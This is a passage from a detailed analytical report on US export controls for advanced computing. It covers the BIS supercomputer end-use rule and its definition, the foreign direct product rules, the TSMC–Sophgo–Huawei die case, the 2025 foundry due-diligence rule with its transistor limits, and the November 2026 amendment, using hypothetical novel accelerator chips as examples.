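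In its 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered companies' questions about how far this extends. The rule does not cover networking equipment for a supercomputer maker's ordinary office network if nobody uses it to build or run the supercomputer. Reselling a finished supercomputer is not one of the listed activities, though a reseller who knows of a violation may commit a separate offence. The bureau contradicts itself on stand-alone data storage, first describing it as not a component of a computer and then as a component for the purposes of this rule.

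Paragraph (a)(1) depends on where the supercomputer is located, so a Chinese company can rent time on one in another country without bringing that machine under the paragraph. One commenter pointed this out after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied that it shared the concern and was considering a response. BIS had partly created the difficulty itself. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's analysis, BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The new section 744.24 partly fills the gap, but only for listed AI chips and related items.

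A neighbouring paragraph, (a)(3), applies based on where the buyer has its headquarters. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to send advanced computing items to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau, even if the company is located elsewhere. This paragraph also covers only listed items, so it does not cover a chip that falls outside the AI chip entry.

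### Exceptions, refusals and letters

No licence exception overrides the supercomputer rule. BIS gave the example of a chip in 3A001 that an exporter could normally send to China as a replacement part without applying for a licence. If the part is for a supercomputer, the exporter must apply for one. In 2023 a commenter asked BIS to allow exceptions for equipment that had reached China lawfully before the rule. BIS refused because it no longer wanted American parts to keep those machines running.

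BIS presumes it will refuse an application for a destination in Group D:5 or Macau, or for a company based there. It presumes approval if the end user has its headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries and does not have a Chinese majority owner. It decides case by case if a foreign-made product does the same job and needs no licence under the section. The maker of Chip A might qualify for case-by-case review, but only if a foreign rival sells a comparable photonic chip.

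These review standards are one of the main changes since 2022. Originally, applications for American and allied companies in China were only exempt from the presumption of denial. BIS also extended the rule from China to Macau and the rest of Group D:5, and reworded the text on components. The list of covered entries and the definition of a supercomputer are essentially unchanged.

Paragraph (b) also lets BIS send a company an is-informed letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a supercomputer. This power covers "any item subject to the EAR", including EAR99 items, and does not depend on what the company knew beforehand. In April 2025 the government cited the risk of supercomputer use when it required Nvidia to get licences for the H20, a data centre chip made for the Chinese market.

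### How the classification of a novel chip matters

Paragraph (a)(1) applies only to the entries it lists, which do not include EAR99. BIS wrote the same section's rule for chip factories more broadly. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) explains that the paragraph on factories making advanced chips in China covers all items subject to the EAR, even EAR99 screws and tubing. An exporter may therefore need a licence to send screws to a chip factory but not to send an EAR99 processor to a supercomputer.

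| Entry | Licence for China because of the entry | Supercomputer rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3A001, 4A004 | generally yes | applies, and removes licence exceptions |
| 3A991, 4A994, 5A992 | no | applies |
| EAR99 | no | does not apply |
| 3A090, 4A090 | yes | does not list them |

The rule makes the most difference to 3A991 and 4A994, which cover less powerful chips and computers. In October 2022 BIS added a paragraph to 3A991 for chips below the limits of the AI chip entry, with a threshold of only 8 trillion operations per second. Chip A performs about 328 trillion at four bits, counting each multiplication and addition separately, so it almost certainly belongs in 3A991 if it is the kind of integrated circuit the entry covers. The same is true of Chip B, the analog in-memory chip. Chip C, the spiking chip, has no agreed operation count, so its maker can more easily argue that it is EAR99.

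A chip with encryption functions may instead belong in the 5A entries. The supercomputer rule can still apply to it, because the rule also lists 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992. One commenter objected that the rule could even block a standard laptop in 5A992 if somebody used it in a supercomputer, but BIS did not exempt such products.

Entry 4A004 covers optical and neural computers and components specially designed for them, with no performance threshold. If Chip A belonged there, its seller would generally need a licence for China even without the supercomputer rule. The control list defines an optical computer as one whose logic elements are based on directly coupled optical devices. Chip A uses ordinary electronics for logic and to carry data between steps, so it probably does not meet this definition. A neural computer must have hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections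 in response to earlier data. Chip C might meet that test if it learns while it runs, but is less likely to if it only applies weights trained elsewhere.

Entry 3A001 raises a similar problem. It includes certain optical integrated circuits for signal processing that contain their own laser, and it lists "neural network integrated circuits" without defining them. A broad reading of that term would cover any AI chip, but then BIS would hardly have needed to create 3A090. A narrow reading covers circuits that physically imitate a neural network, and Chips B and C come closer to this than a GPU does. A maker that wants to treat such a chip as 3A991 should ask BIS for a classification before shipping it to China.

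### What counts as a supercomputer

The EAR define a supercomputer as a computing system with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a quadrillion floating-point operations per second. Scientists often use 64-bit numbers in simulations where small rounding errors could build up, such as simulations of a nuclear explosion, but AI models need much less precision.

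The space is about 1,180 cubic metres, enough for 400 racks of the size given as an example in a note to the definition (4 × 4 × 6.5 feet). The limit keeps the definition from covering computers scattered across a large site. The limit is hard to exploit with modern hardware, as the GPU figures below show.

The June 2016 list from TOP500 (2016), which ranks the world's fastest computers, includes two Chinese machines, Sunway TaihuLight and Tianhe-2. Sunway TaihuLight's theoretical peak of 125.4 petaflops at 64 bits is above the rule's threshold, while Tianhe-2's peak of 54.9 is below it. The 2015 Entity List entries for Tianhe-2's builder and host centre therefore restricted sales for a machine too small to be covered by the later end-use rule.

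Nvidia's H100, a conventional data centre GPU released in 2022, has a peak of about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second when it uses its matrix units. About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops. With eight GPUs to a server and four servers to a rack, they fill 47 racks, well within the space of 400. To stay below the limit by spreading them out, the operator would have to install fewer than four H100s per rack-sized space.

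The figures for a real machine are close to this. Eagle, a Microsoft system with 14,400 H100s, has a peak of 846.84 petaflops in the ranking as WikiChip reproduces it. That is about 59 trillion operations per second for each GPU, so about 1,700 GPUs would be enough.

The H20 instead reaches the threshold through its 32-bit performance. Each chip performs about 44 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, but only about 1 trillion at 64 bits. Some 4,600 H20s together exceed 200 petaflops and qualify as a supercomputer, even though each chip has a TPP of only about 2,370.

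Chips A and B contribute nothing to either total, because neither performs 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point operations in hardware. The figures are based on the assumption that Chip B works at eight bits. The table compares clusters of these chips with clusters of GPUs, excluding the host processors.

| Cluster | Combined TPP | Petaflops at 64 bits | Petaflops at 32 bits | Supercomputer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
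| 1,500 H100s | about 23.7 million | 100 | 100 | yes |
| 4,600 H20s | about 10.9 million | 5 | 202 | yes |
| 18,000 Chip As, at 4 bits | about 23.6 million | 0 | 0 | no |
| 12,000 Chip Bs | 24 million | 0 | 0 | no |

The clusters of Chips A and B match the cluster of H100s in TPP. They could do a comparable amount of AI work if their software and memory kept up, which is a large assumption for new hardware. Under the supercomputer definition, their capacity is zero, and it would still be zero if the clusters were ten times larger.

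The supercomputer rule is an end-use control, but it defines that use by technical parameters. For chips that work at low precision, the definition is narrower than the AI chip entry it is supposed to back up, because TPP, the metric in that entry, partly counts four-bit operations and the supercomputer definition does not count them at all. An exporter who knows every detail of the buyer's plans may still need no licence under the supercomputer rule, because the planned machine does not meet the legal definition of a supercomputer.

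### Whether the rest of the machine can qualify

A cluster of Chip As also contains ordinary processors, which run the operating system and pass data to the accelerators. The definition refers to the system's collective capacity, so these processors' floating-point operations count towards the threshold. If they reach it by themselves, the whole system is a supercomputer, and an exporter who knows this needs a licence for every chip that goes into it and falls under a listed entry, including Chip A.

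If the 18,000 Chip As are in servers that each hold four of them and two host processors, the cluster has 9,000 host processors. A 48-core processor like those in Eagle has a theoretical peak of about 3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so the hosts total about 28 petaflops, far below the limit. The largest recent server processors have 192 cores and reach about 14 trillion. With those, the total is about 125 petaflops and the rule applies. The result is the same at 32 bits, because both the processors' speed and the limit double.

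The operator can usually choose between the two. A cluster that mainly runs AI models on accelerators may not need the most powerful hosts, and an operator who knows the rule has a reason to buy less powerful ones. The argument from host processors is therefore legally sound, but it applies mostly to buyers who are not trying to avoid the definition or who also need a large conventional machine.

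The rule works better when a buyer adds novel accelerators to a machine that is already a supercomputer. If the operator of Sunway TaihuLight ordered 100 Chip As to speed up its AI work, the chips would become part of a system above the limit, whatever their own TPP. The same would apply to accelerators in the same hall as a large GPU cluster if a fast network joined the two into one system.

The definition does not provide for converting low-precision operations into 64-bit equivalents. BIS wrote a measure weighted by bit length into 3A090 in the same 2022 rule, which suggests that it would have included one here if it had wanted to. Sixteen four-bit operations involve as many bits as one 64-bit operation, so with such a conversion each Chip A would count as about 20 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and about 4,900 of them would make a supercomputer.

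A more technical version of the argument relies on emulation. Programmers can build accurate 64-bit arithmetic out of many eight-bit operations, which is now a practical way to run some scientific software on AI chips. If theoretical capacity included emulated operations, many digital low-precision chips would count. Chips A and B are poor candidates for emulation, however, because the method needs exact intermediate results and the chips' analog circuits introduce small errors.

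BIS has not settled the point in its published answers to comments on the 2022 rule. It sorted the comments into 78 topics and placed two under the definition of a supercomputer. One commenter asked what a note to the definition meant by "closely coupled" cores. BIS replied that the note describes a typical supercomputer, with thousands of cores working in parallel in one place over a fast network, and adds no requirements to the main definition. Computers linked over long distances through the internet do not qualify. The other commenter complained that the threshold was easy to reach and asked BIS to identify the items of real concern. BIS answered that the definition already had "clear technical parameters".

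Neither commenter asked about low-precision arithmetic, and National Law Review (2022) does not list the definition among the topics of BIS's first set of FAQs. But the reply about clear technical parameters supports the literal reading, in which only 64-bit and 32-bit operations count. An exporter who relies on that reading for a large cluster would still be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion, since BIS could respond by sending it a letter under paragraph (b).

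### Finding out about the machine

An exporter usually knows only about its own part of a system, but it needs some information about the rest to tell whether the rule applies. A chipmaker knows how many accelerators it has sold, but it may not know which host processors the customer has bought or whether there is a GPU cluster nearby.

Whether a customer's computer counts as a supercomputer can also change after the sale. One commenter noted that an operator could quietly upgrade a smaller Chinese computer past the threshold with parts from other suppliers, which would make the customer's earlier statement out of date. The commenter asked BIS to publish a list of known supercomputers. BIS said only that it would keep adding organisations involved with supercomputers to the Entity List.

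It also said that exporters should evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business. It encouraged them to get end-use statements, but did not expect one from every computer user in China. Reasonable checks include public information, market data and the product's capabilities. Public information has become less useful because China's leading centres have stopped submitting their newest machines to the TOP500 ranking.

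Even so, a computer's size is easier to investigate than its military purpose. A customer who wants help installing Chip A will normally have to describe the servers and the network, and the maker's engineers may be able to calculate the total petaflops from that description.

### Foreign-made chips

Because section 744.23 applies only to items subject to the EAR, BIS wrote two foreign direct product rules for supercomputing in October 2022, alongside one for AI chips. Like the Huawei rule, they cover foreign-made products that depend on specified US technology, software or factory equipment. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on US technology are made abroad, so ordinary controls on exports from the United States would have little effect.

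The supercomputer rule, section 734.9(i), applies if the seller knows that the foreign-made item will go into a supercomputer in one of the covered destinations, or into a component or equipment for one. It has no performance threshold for the item itself. Suppose the Canadian version of Chip A came from a factory with the necessary American equipment and was going to Sunway TaihuLight. The chip would be subject to the EAR despite its low TPP, and if it were classified under 3A991, the seller would need a licence under section 744.23.

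It is less clear whether a foreign-made EAR99 chip needs a licence. BIS described the product scope of the two rules as "generally" matching and wrote that items covered by the jurisdiction rule should also need a licence. But section 744.23(a)(1), which creates the licence requirement, does not list EAR99. Under that wording, the chip could be subject to the EAR but need no licence unless BIS sent the seller a letter.

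**The footnote 4 rule, section 734.9(e)(2).** BIS added a "footnote 4" designation to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. They include the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centres, Sugon and the processor designer Phytium. Others are better known for AI than for supercomputers, such as the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and the speech recognition company iFlytek.

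This rule covers foreign-made items that depend on the specified US technology or equipment if a footnote 4 organisation is a party to the sale, for example as buyer or end user. It also covers them if they go into the development or production of a part, component or piece of equipment that such an organisation makes, buys or orders. In both cases, the rule applies only if the seller knows of the connection. The seller then needs a licence whether the chip is in 3A991 or EAR99, and whether or not anybody is building a supercomputer, so the doubts about 64-bit arithmetic have no effect here.

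BIS reads the rule broadly where a footnote 4 organisation has made part of the final product. Suppose an unlisted company buys a server from Sugon and installs the Canadian Chip A in it for an unlisted customer. Asked about a similar arrangement, BIS said a licence is needed even if the listed company receives neither the chip nor payment for the work, because adding the chip continues production of the listed company's equipment.

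If a footnote 4 entity is only a shareholder, BIS would look at the facts to decide whether it was really a party to the sale, for example because it would end up using the chips. The affiliates rule does not currently apply, because BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspended it until 10 January 2027.

Unlike the supercomputer and footnote 4 rules, **the advanced computing rule, section 734.9(h)**, covers only items whose performance meets the limits of 3A090, 4A090 or related entries. It originally applied to items bound for China, and Morrison Foerster notes that it now applies to destinations worldwide. The change does not affect a Canadian Chip A at four bits, because its TPP is too low to meet those limits.

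The table applies the three rules to the Canadian Chip A at four bits, assuming that its factory uses the specified American equipment.

| Buyer in China, and what the seller knows | Relevant rule | Chip in 3A991 | Chip in EAR99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted data centre operator, no supercomputer | advanced computing | no licence | no licence |
| Unlisted operator of a supercomputer | supercomputer | licence | probably no licence |
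| Footnote 4 organisation | footnote 4 | licence | licence |

Some companies asked BIS to remove less sensitive products from the China-focused rules. One commenter argued that foreign manufacturers would otherwise design American technology out of their products, and that EAR99 items and items in entries like 3A991 should never be covered. BIS declined because the level of technology may not matter for many of these items. That reasoning reasonably applies to a host processor or a low-precision accelerator in a weapons laboratory.

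Another commenter objected that foreign manufacturers would need to know too much about their customers' customers. A factory in Canada or Taiwan would have to find out whether a footnote 4 company was involved, whether the chip met the AI thresholds, and whether it would end up in a supercomputer. BIS accepted that the rules increased the burden. It broadened a model certificate, which a manufacturer can ask its customer to sign, to cover all of the foreign direct product rules. Even with a certificate, the manufacturer relies mainly on what the customer tells it about the chip and its destination.

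## Checks at the foundry, 2024 to 2026

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. It knows how it made a chip, but it usually has to rely on the customer to say what the chip can do and who will use it. In October 2024 TSMC, the world's largest foundry, learned that some of its dies were in processors sold by Huawei, a company it had stopped supplying four years earlier.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

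TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart to study them, found one of the dies in an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI accelerator for data centres. It told TSMC, which told the US Commerce Department. The die matched a design that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese company with links to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo said it had never had a business relationship with Huawei.

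In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, put the number at almost three million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two dies in one package, so two million dies would make about a million 910Cs, before losses in assembly.

TSMC believed it was working for Sophgo. Little is public about what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's speed or purpose, but the die was unusually large. Analysts put its area at about 665 square millimetres. TSMC's 7 nm process can fit about 91 million transistors on a square millimetre, which gives about 61 billion for the whole die. BIS guidance from October 2023 treated a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag. The Ascend 910B has both, but a foundry that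 ships a bare die may not know what memory another company will add.

If TSMC had known, in the EAR's broad sense, that the dies were for Huawei, it would have needed a licence under the footnote 1 rule. It may have needed one even without that knowledge, because the Ascend 910B has a TPP above 4,800, which is high enough for the advanced computing foreign direct product rule.

According to press reports, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter in November 2024 ordering it to stop shipping certain AI chips of 7 nm or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other organisations to the Entity List. Of the 16, 14 were in China and two in Singapore. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the department's investigation of TSMC could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC said it was cooperating. The department had announced no outcome by the autumn of 2025.

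### Why BIS chose to count transistors

BIS issued a general rule for foundries, usually called the foundry due diligence rule, in the same month as the Entity List additions. BIS (2025) presented it partly as an answer to chip companies, which had asked since 2022 for more detailed guidance on confirming that a chip was below the limits of 3A090. It also reported persistent efforts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

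The existing red flag did not cover chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, which can still reach the limits of 3A090. A foundry with an order for a 45-billion-transistor chip had no guidance on whether to believe the customer's figures. BIS also described how a customer could evade the red flag by ordering a die just below 50 billion transistors and then hiring an OSAT, a company that packages and tests finished dies, to build it into a product that exceeds the limits.

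Foundries cannot easily check a chip's performance themselves. According to BIS, a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse confidential files such as the chip's design, and even with the design file it can be hard to work out how fast the chip will run. BIS wanted criteria that a foundry could verify, so it chose the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry can find out from the packaging company.

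3A090 sets thresholds for performance, which neither criterion measures. A conventional digital chip with many transistors, made on an advanced process, is likely to be fast, and BIS relied on that connection.

### How the January 2025 rule works

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It added a note to paragraph 3A090.a that applies when a foundry or an OSAT exports a logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. The exporter must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a item for data centres, whatever the customer says.

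Under the note, the chip is presumed to be for data centres, so a foundry must overcome that presumption before it can use the exclusion for chips meant for other markets, such as phones. BIS exempted items in 4A090 and a few related computer entries from the presumption, so it mainly affects shipments from foundries to chip designers and packaging companies.

The original rule gave the exporter three ways to overcome the presumption:

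1. An approved or authorised designer designed the chip.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
3. An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

Any one of these is enough. If none is available, the foundry or OSAT must follow all the rules for a 3A090.a item, including any licence requirement for the destination or customer.

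The presumption determines only how the exporter must classify the chip for the shipment; it does not establish the chip's actual performance. A chip that meets the performance thresholds is still controlled even if the exporter overcomes the presumption. For example, a foundry that knows a chip's TPP is 5,000 still needs a licence to export it to China, even if the transistor count is low.

BIS named 33 approved designers in the first list. They include Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, and less obvious companies such as Boeing and the payments company Block. The committee that decides on the Entity List also decides on this one. Its criteria include a company's record on export controls, its ownership, its ability to prevent diversion and whether it has long bought advanced chips. A company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or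 Group D:5 cannot apply, because BIS expects that it could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not individually vetted. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and members of international export control agreements. Neither they nor their ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a Group D:5 country. They must also agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS.

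This status was meant to be temporary. Under the original rule, a designer that wanted to stay authorised after 13 April 2026 had to apply for approval, and its status would end 180 days after it applied. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the date to 31 December 2026. Applications must arrive by then, and applicants may count as authorised for a further 180 days, so a designer that applies on the last day could keep the status until about the end of June 2027.

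A foundry that makes 3A090.a chips, including presumed ones, for an authorised designer must report to BIS every quarter. It does not have to report on approved designers. The report gives the designer's name and address, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantities sold. The first one, for February to April 2025, was due on 31 May 2025. The foundry also completes a questionnaire about whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether any party is on a US government screening list, and whether somebody seems to be paying too much. BIS treats an unresolved "yes" as a red flag. It put the duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and they have far more customers.

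The first list of approved packaging companies (OSATs) had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC itself. All have their headquarters outside Group D:5 and Macau. An approved OSAT's statement has legal weight because BIS considers these companies reliable and because a company that assembles the package knows what is in it.

### The transistor limits

The limit in the second and third routes depends on the date and on whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory.

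| Date of export | Package with high-bandwidth memory | Package without it |
|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The transistor count must be below the figure in the table. BIS gave no separate figure for 2028 in its explanation, but the 2027 limit presumably continues. Whether a chip has high-bandwidth memory makes no difference until the end of 2026. It matters under the higher limits that follow, which allow for ordinary chips gaining transistors with each generation, because a chip that needs high-bandwidth memory is more likely to be an AI accelerator.

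The rule calculates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit on a square millimetre, so leaving parts of the die nearly empty doesn't lower the count. The table below uses published density estimates for TSMC's processes to show how large a die can be before it reaches 30 billion transistors.

| Process | Transistors per square millimetre | Die area at 30 billion |
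|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | about 29 million | about 1,030 mm² |
| 7 nm | about 91 million | about 330 mm² |
| 5 nm | about 138 to 171 million | about 175 to 217 mm² |

Lithography equipment cannot print a 16 nm die large enough to reach the limit. Under the original rule, a 16 nm chip for a television triggered the presumption, but the foundry could therefore always overcome it by putting only one die in each package and attesting to the transistor count.

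The Ascend die would have failed because it has about 61 billion transistors, twice the limit. Sophgo could not have changed that by describing the chip differently, because TSMC knew the process and the die area. If Sophgo had asked for bare dies so that an unlisted company could package them, no eligible company could have attested to the count, and the presumption would have remained. BIS also applied the limit to the whole package, so splitting the design into smaller dies and joining them later would not have avoided it.

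Small, efficient chips made with the most modern processes cast doubt on BIS's statement that a chip below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. A chip with a fifth of the area and performance of Nvidia's H100 would measure about 163 square millimetres, with a TPP of about 3,170 and a performance density of about 19. If its maker sold it for data centres, it would clearly belong in 3A090.a. Under the rule's method, however, its estimated transistor count would be between 22 and 28 billion, depending on the estimate of density, so a designer who lied about its speed could have got it past the transistor check. The foundry would still have had to respond to other red flags, but it would again have had to judge the customer's honesty.

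### The costs to chip companies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group of American chip companies, filed comments on the rule in March 2025 (SIA, 2025). By its count, its members make up more than 99 per cent of the US industry by revenue and almost two-thirds of foreign chip companies. The comments also covered the changes that BIS made alongside the rule to its December 2024 controls on memory and chip factories. The rule affects SIA's members very unevenly, because several of the largest American designers were on the approved list from the start, while smaller ones had to rely on the other routes.

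The rule's most obvious drawback is its choice of manufacturing process. Foundries had been making 16 and 14 nm chips for about a decade when BIS wrote the rule, and most of those chips have nothing to do with AI training. BIS acknowledged that the presumption could cover many low-risk sales and said it had provided the three routes for that reason. It expected most designers to proceed without a licence, because Taiwan and the countries in Groups A:1 and A:5 account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. It estimated that the rule would add 375 licence applications a year.

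Start-ups are at a disadvantage, which matters more for novel accelerators. A company that has designed its first spiking chip has no long history of buying advanced chips and no export record for the committee to examine. It can apply, because BIS accepts companies with "credible plans" to design chips, but Nvidia was approved automatically under the rule. A refusal does not by itself create a new licence requirement or prevent the company from applying again.

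The rule also affects companies that move chips between production stages. Licence exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets exporters send AI chips without a licence to many private companies outside Group D:5 and Macau for development, production or storage. In January 2025 BIS limited this exception for 3A090.a chips to those designed by approved or authorised companies. A foundry therefore cannot use it to ship a presumed 3A090.a chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

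### Calls for enforcement

The presumption matters only where a real 3A090.a chip would need a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published a day before the foundry rule, required a licence for such chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster describes the result as a long period of uncertainty about which parts of it were still valid.

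The foundry rule was a separate measure and remained in the regulations, but it referred to the worldwide requirement. Once BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement, an exporter could reasonably ask whether a presumed 3A090.a chip needed a licence for a place such as Singapore.

In June 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator urged the administration to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS had just confirmed the licence requirement for sales to these subsidiaries, but the senators were concerned about chips that the subsidiaries might design themselves and order from a foundry.

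Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that in August a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce the due diligence rule of January 2025, so that chipmakers would investigate their customers adequately. The rule had been in force for 19 months by then.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether foundries were breaking the rule or using the routes it offered. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until November 2026. Reuters could not verify how the designers had obtained their chips. A Chinese designer could not be approved or authorised, but TSMC could lawfully make it a 7 nm chip of up to about 330 square millimetres if TSMC also packaged the chip and no other rule applied.

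### The November 2026 amendment

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule is best known for its control on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, but it also reduced the number of ways that designers in places where AI chips need a licence can overcome the presumption. The bureau said the change was meant to give the government oversight of companies from certain countries that use chip factories in other countries.

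These designers can no longer use the two routes based on a transistor count. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and whether it applies can depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The places with a licence requirement include China, Singapore and Malaysia.

Designers elsewhere can still use the transistor count. The effect on the others depends on whether they can apply for approval. A Singaporean company with no Chinese parent can apply, and if BIS approves it, the foundry can overcome the presumption again. A company headquartered in China cannot, so its foundry needs a licence for every new logic chip at 16 nm or below, even one far too slow to train an AI model, unless a licence exception applies.

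Within days, TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to The Straits Times. Before the change, TSMC could check the computing power and other technical features of certain Chinese designs to see whether they fell outside the controls. The Financial Times reported that Samsung also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

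The amendment affects many products that are not AI accelerators. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported that it threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A 16 nm television chip could easily pass the transistor check in October 2026, but in December Chinese designers could no longer use that check. MediaTek and Realtek, which sell chips for many of the same products, are approved designers, so they avoid this problem. The amendment may therefore shift orders from Chinese designers to Taiwanese ones in markets that have little to do with military AI.

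Foundries and packagers outside China lose business too. 이 (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper ETNews that the United States had sharply cut back the fast track through approved OSATs (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). According to the article, the aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and there were fears that the change would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies.

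The result now depends heavily on the designer's identity, so a Chinese company has a strong reason to order through a front company in a country where the transistor routes remain open. TSMC's guidance calls for closer checks of where a customer operates, who owns it, who packages its chips and how the chips will travel. The Straits Times reported that these checks extend to orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. A foundry can measure a die, but it has to rely on company registers and the customer's own papers to find out who controls the designer. If Huawei could order through a company like Sophgo, it could presumably also order through a less conspicuous company in Europe.

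### The example chips at the foundry

Chips A and B do not trigger the presumption in either version of the rule. Chip A, the photonic accelerator, contains no silicon from an advanced process, and Chip B, the analog in-memory chip, is made on a planar 28 nm process. A designer in Shenzhen could order either from TSMC, and TSMC would not need anyone's attestation about the chip's transistors.

Chip C, the spiking chip, triggers the presumption because it is made on a non-planar 7 nm process. The rule calculates the number of transistors from the area of the die. If the die measures 250 square millimetres, the result is about 23 billion, and Chip C passes. If its designer spread the same transistors over 350 square millimetres, the result would be about 32 billion and Chip C would fail, even though its actual count of 20 billion is below the limit.

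The table assumes the smaller die and that TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan. None of the designers is on BIS's approved list.

| Designer of Chip C | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company, no Chinese parent | TSMC can overcome the presumption | TSMC can overcome the presumption |
| Singaporean company, no Chinese parent | TSMC can overcome it with the count | presumption stands unless BIS approves the designer |
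| German company with a Chinese parent | TSMC can overcome it with the count | presumption stands |
| Chinese company | TSMC can overcome it with the count | presumption stands |

The German company without a Chinese parent can use either authorised status or the transistor count to overcome the presumption. If it misses the 31 December 2026 deadline for approval, it can rely only on the transistor count, so the deadline matters mostly to designers of larger chips. The presumption rarely matters if TSMC sends the finished chips straight to Germany, because even a real 3A090.a chip would normally need no licence to go there. It matters more if TSMC sends bare dies to a packaging company in Malaysia.

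The rule gives a clear answer for each designer without anyone having to work out Chip C's TPP, but it doesn't measure what the chip can do. The same chip is presumed to be an AI chip when a Singaporean company orders it and is treated as an ordinary chip when a German company does.

Approving a designer does not solve the measurement problem either. BIS expects an approved designer to attest to a chip's TPP and performance density, but there is no agreed way to calculate Chip C's TPP. An honest designer could choose a low figure based on the operations the chip normally performs, or a high one based on the most its circuits could perform if every input carried a pulse. The foundry would have no better basis for choosing between them.

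### False descriptions and poor measures

The foundry rule works best when a chip has a well-defined TPP and the customer conceals it, as appears to have happened with Sophgo's order. The foundry can still roughly estimate the chip's performance from its manufacturing process and size, and BIS lets it act on that estimate without proving that the customer lied. If a Chinese company ordered a large conventional accelerator and called it a mining chip, the chip would fail the transistor check under the original rule. Under the amended rule, TSMC would need a licence regardless of the chip's size.

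A novel accelerator can be powerful without many advanced transistors. Chip A's designer could publish an accurate datasheet with a TPP of 2,621 at eight bits, and the foundry would still have no reason to apply the presumption. More checking would not help, because the foundry rule does not address the optical elements that do the multiplication.

The same weakness appears with mixed designs. If Chip B includes a modern digital die of 100 square millimetres, the chip meets 3A090.a when its maker sells it for data centres. On a 7 nm process, that die triggers the presumption when the foundry ships it, but it counts as only about 9 billion transistors. A foundry that packaged the whole chip for a German designer could therefore overcome the presumption even though the control list covers the chip. If the foundry knew the TPP, it would still have to classify the chip correctly.

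For a Chinese designer of the same mixed chip, TSMC has needed a licence since November to make the modern die. The designer could avoid the licence requirement by using a 28 nm die to manage the data, though the chip would be somewhat slower and use somewhat more power. BIS's presumption would then no longer apply, but TSMC's own limits on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging might still prevent the order. An analog chip that stores its weights in its own memory cells may need neither the memory nor the packaging.

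The amendment could also make such chips more attractive to Chinese companies, because the designer of an all-28 nm Chip B is unaffected when TSMC closes its newer processes.

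## Letters and guidance for chips below the threshold, 2025

An all-28 nm Chip B passes both the control list and the foundry check, but BIS can still restrict it by sending its seller an is-informed letter. Such a letter requires a licence for specified exports, even if the product falls below every limit in 3A090. In April 2025 BIS used this power on the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below those limits. A month later BIS published three guidance documents on AI chips, mostly those above the limits.

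### How a letter creates a licence requirement

BIS can send such letters under several sections of the EAR, each covering a different risk. Sections 744.2 to 744.4 cover nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Sections 744.21 and 744.22 cover military and military-intelligence uses, and section 744.23(b) covers supercomputers.

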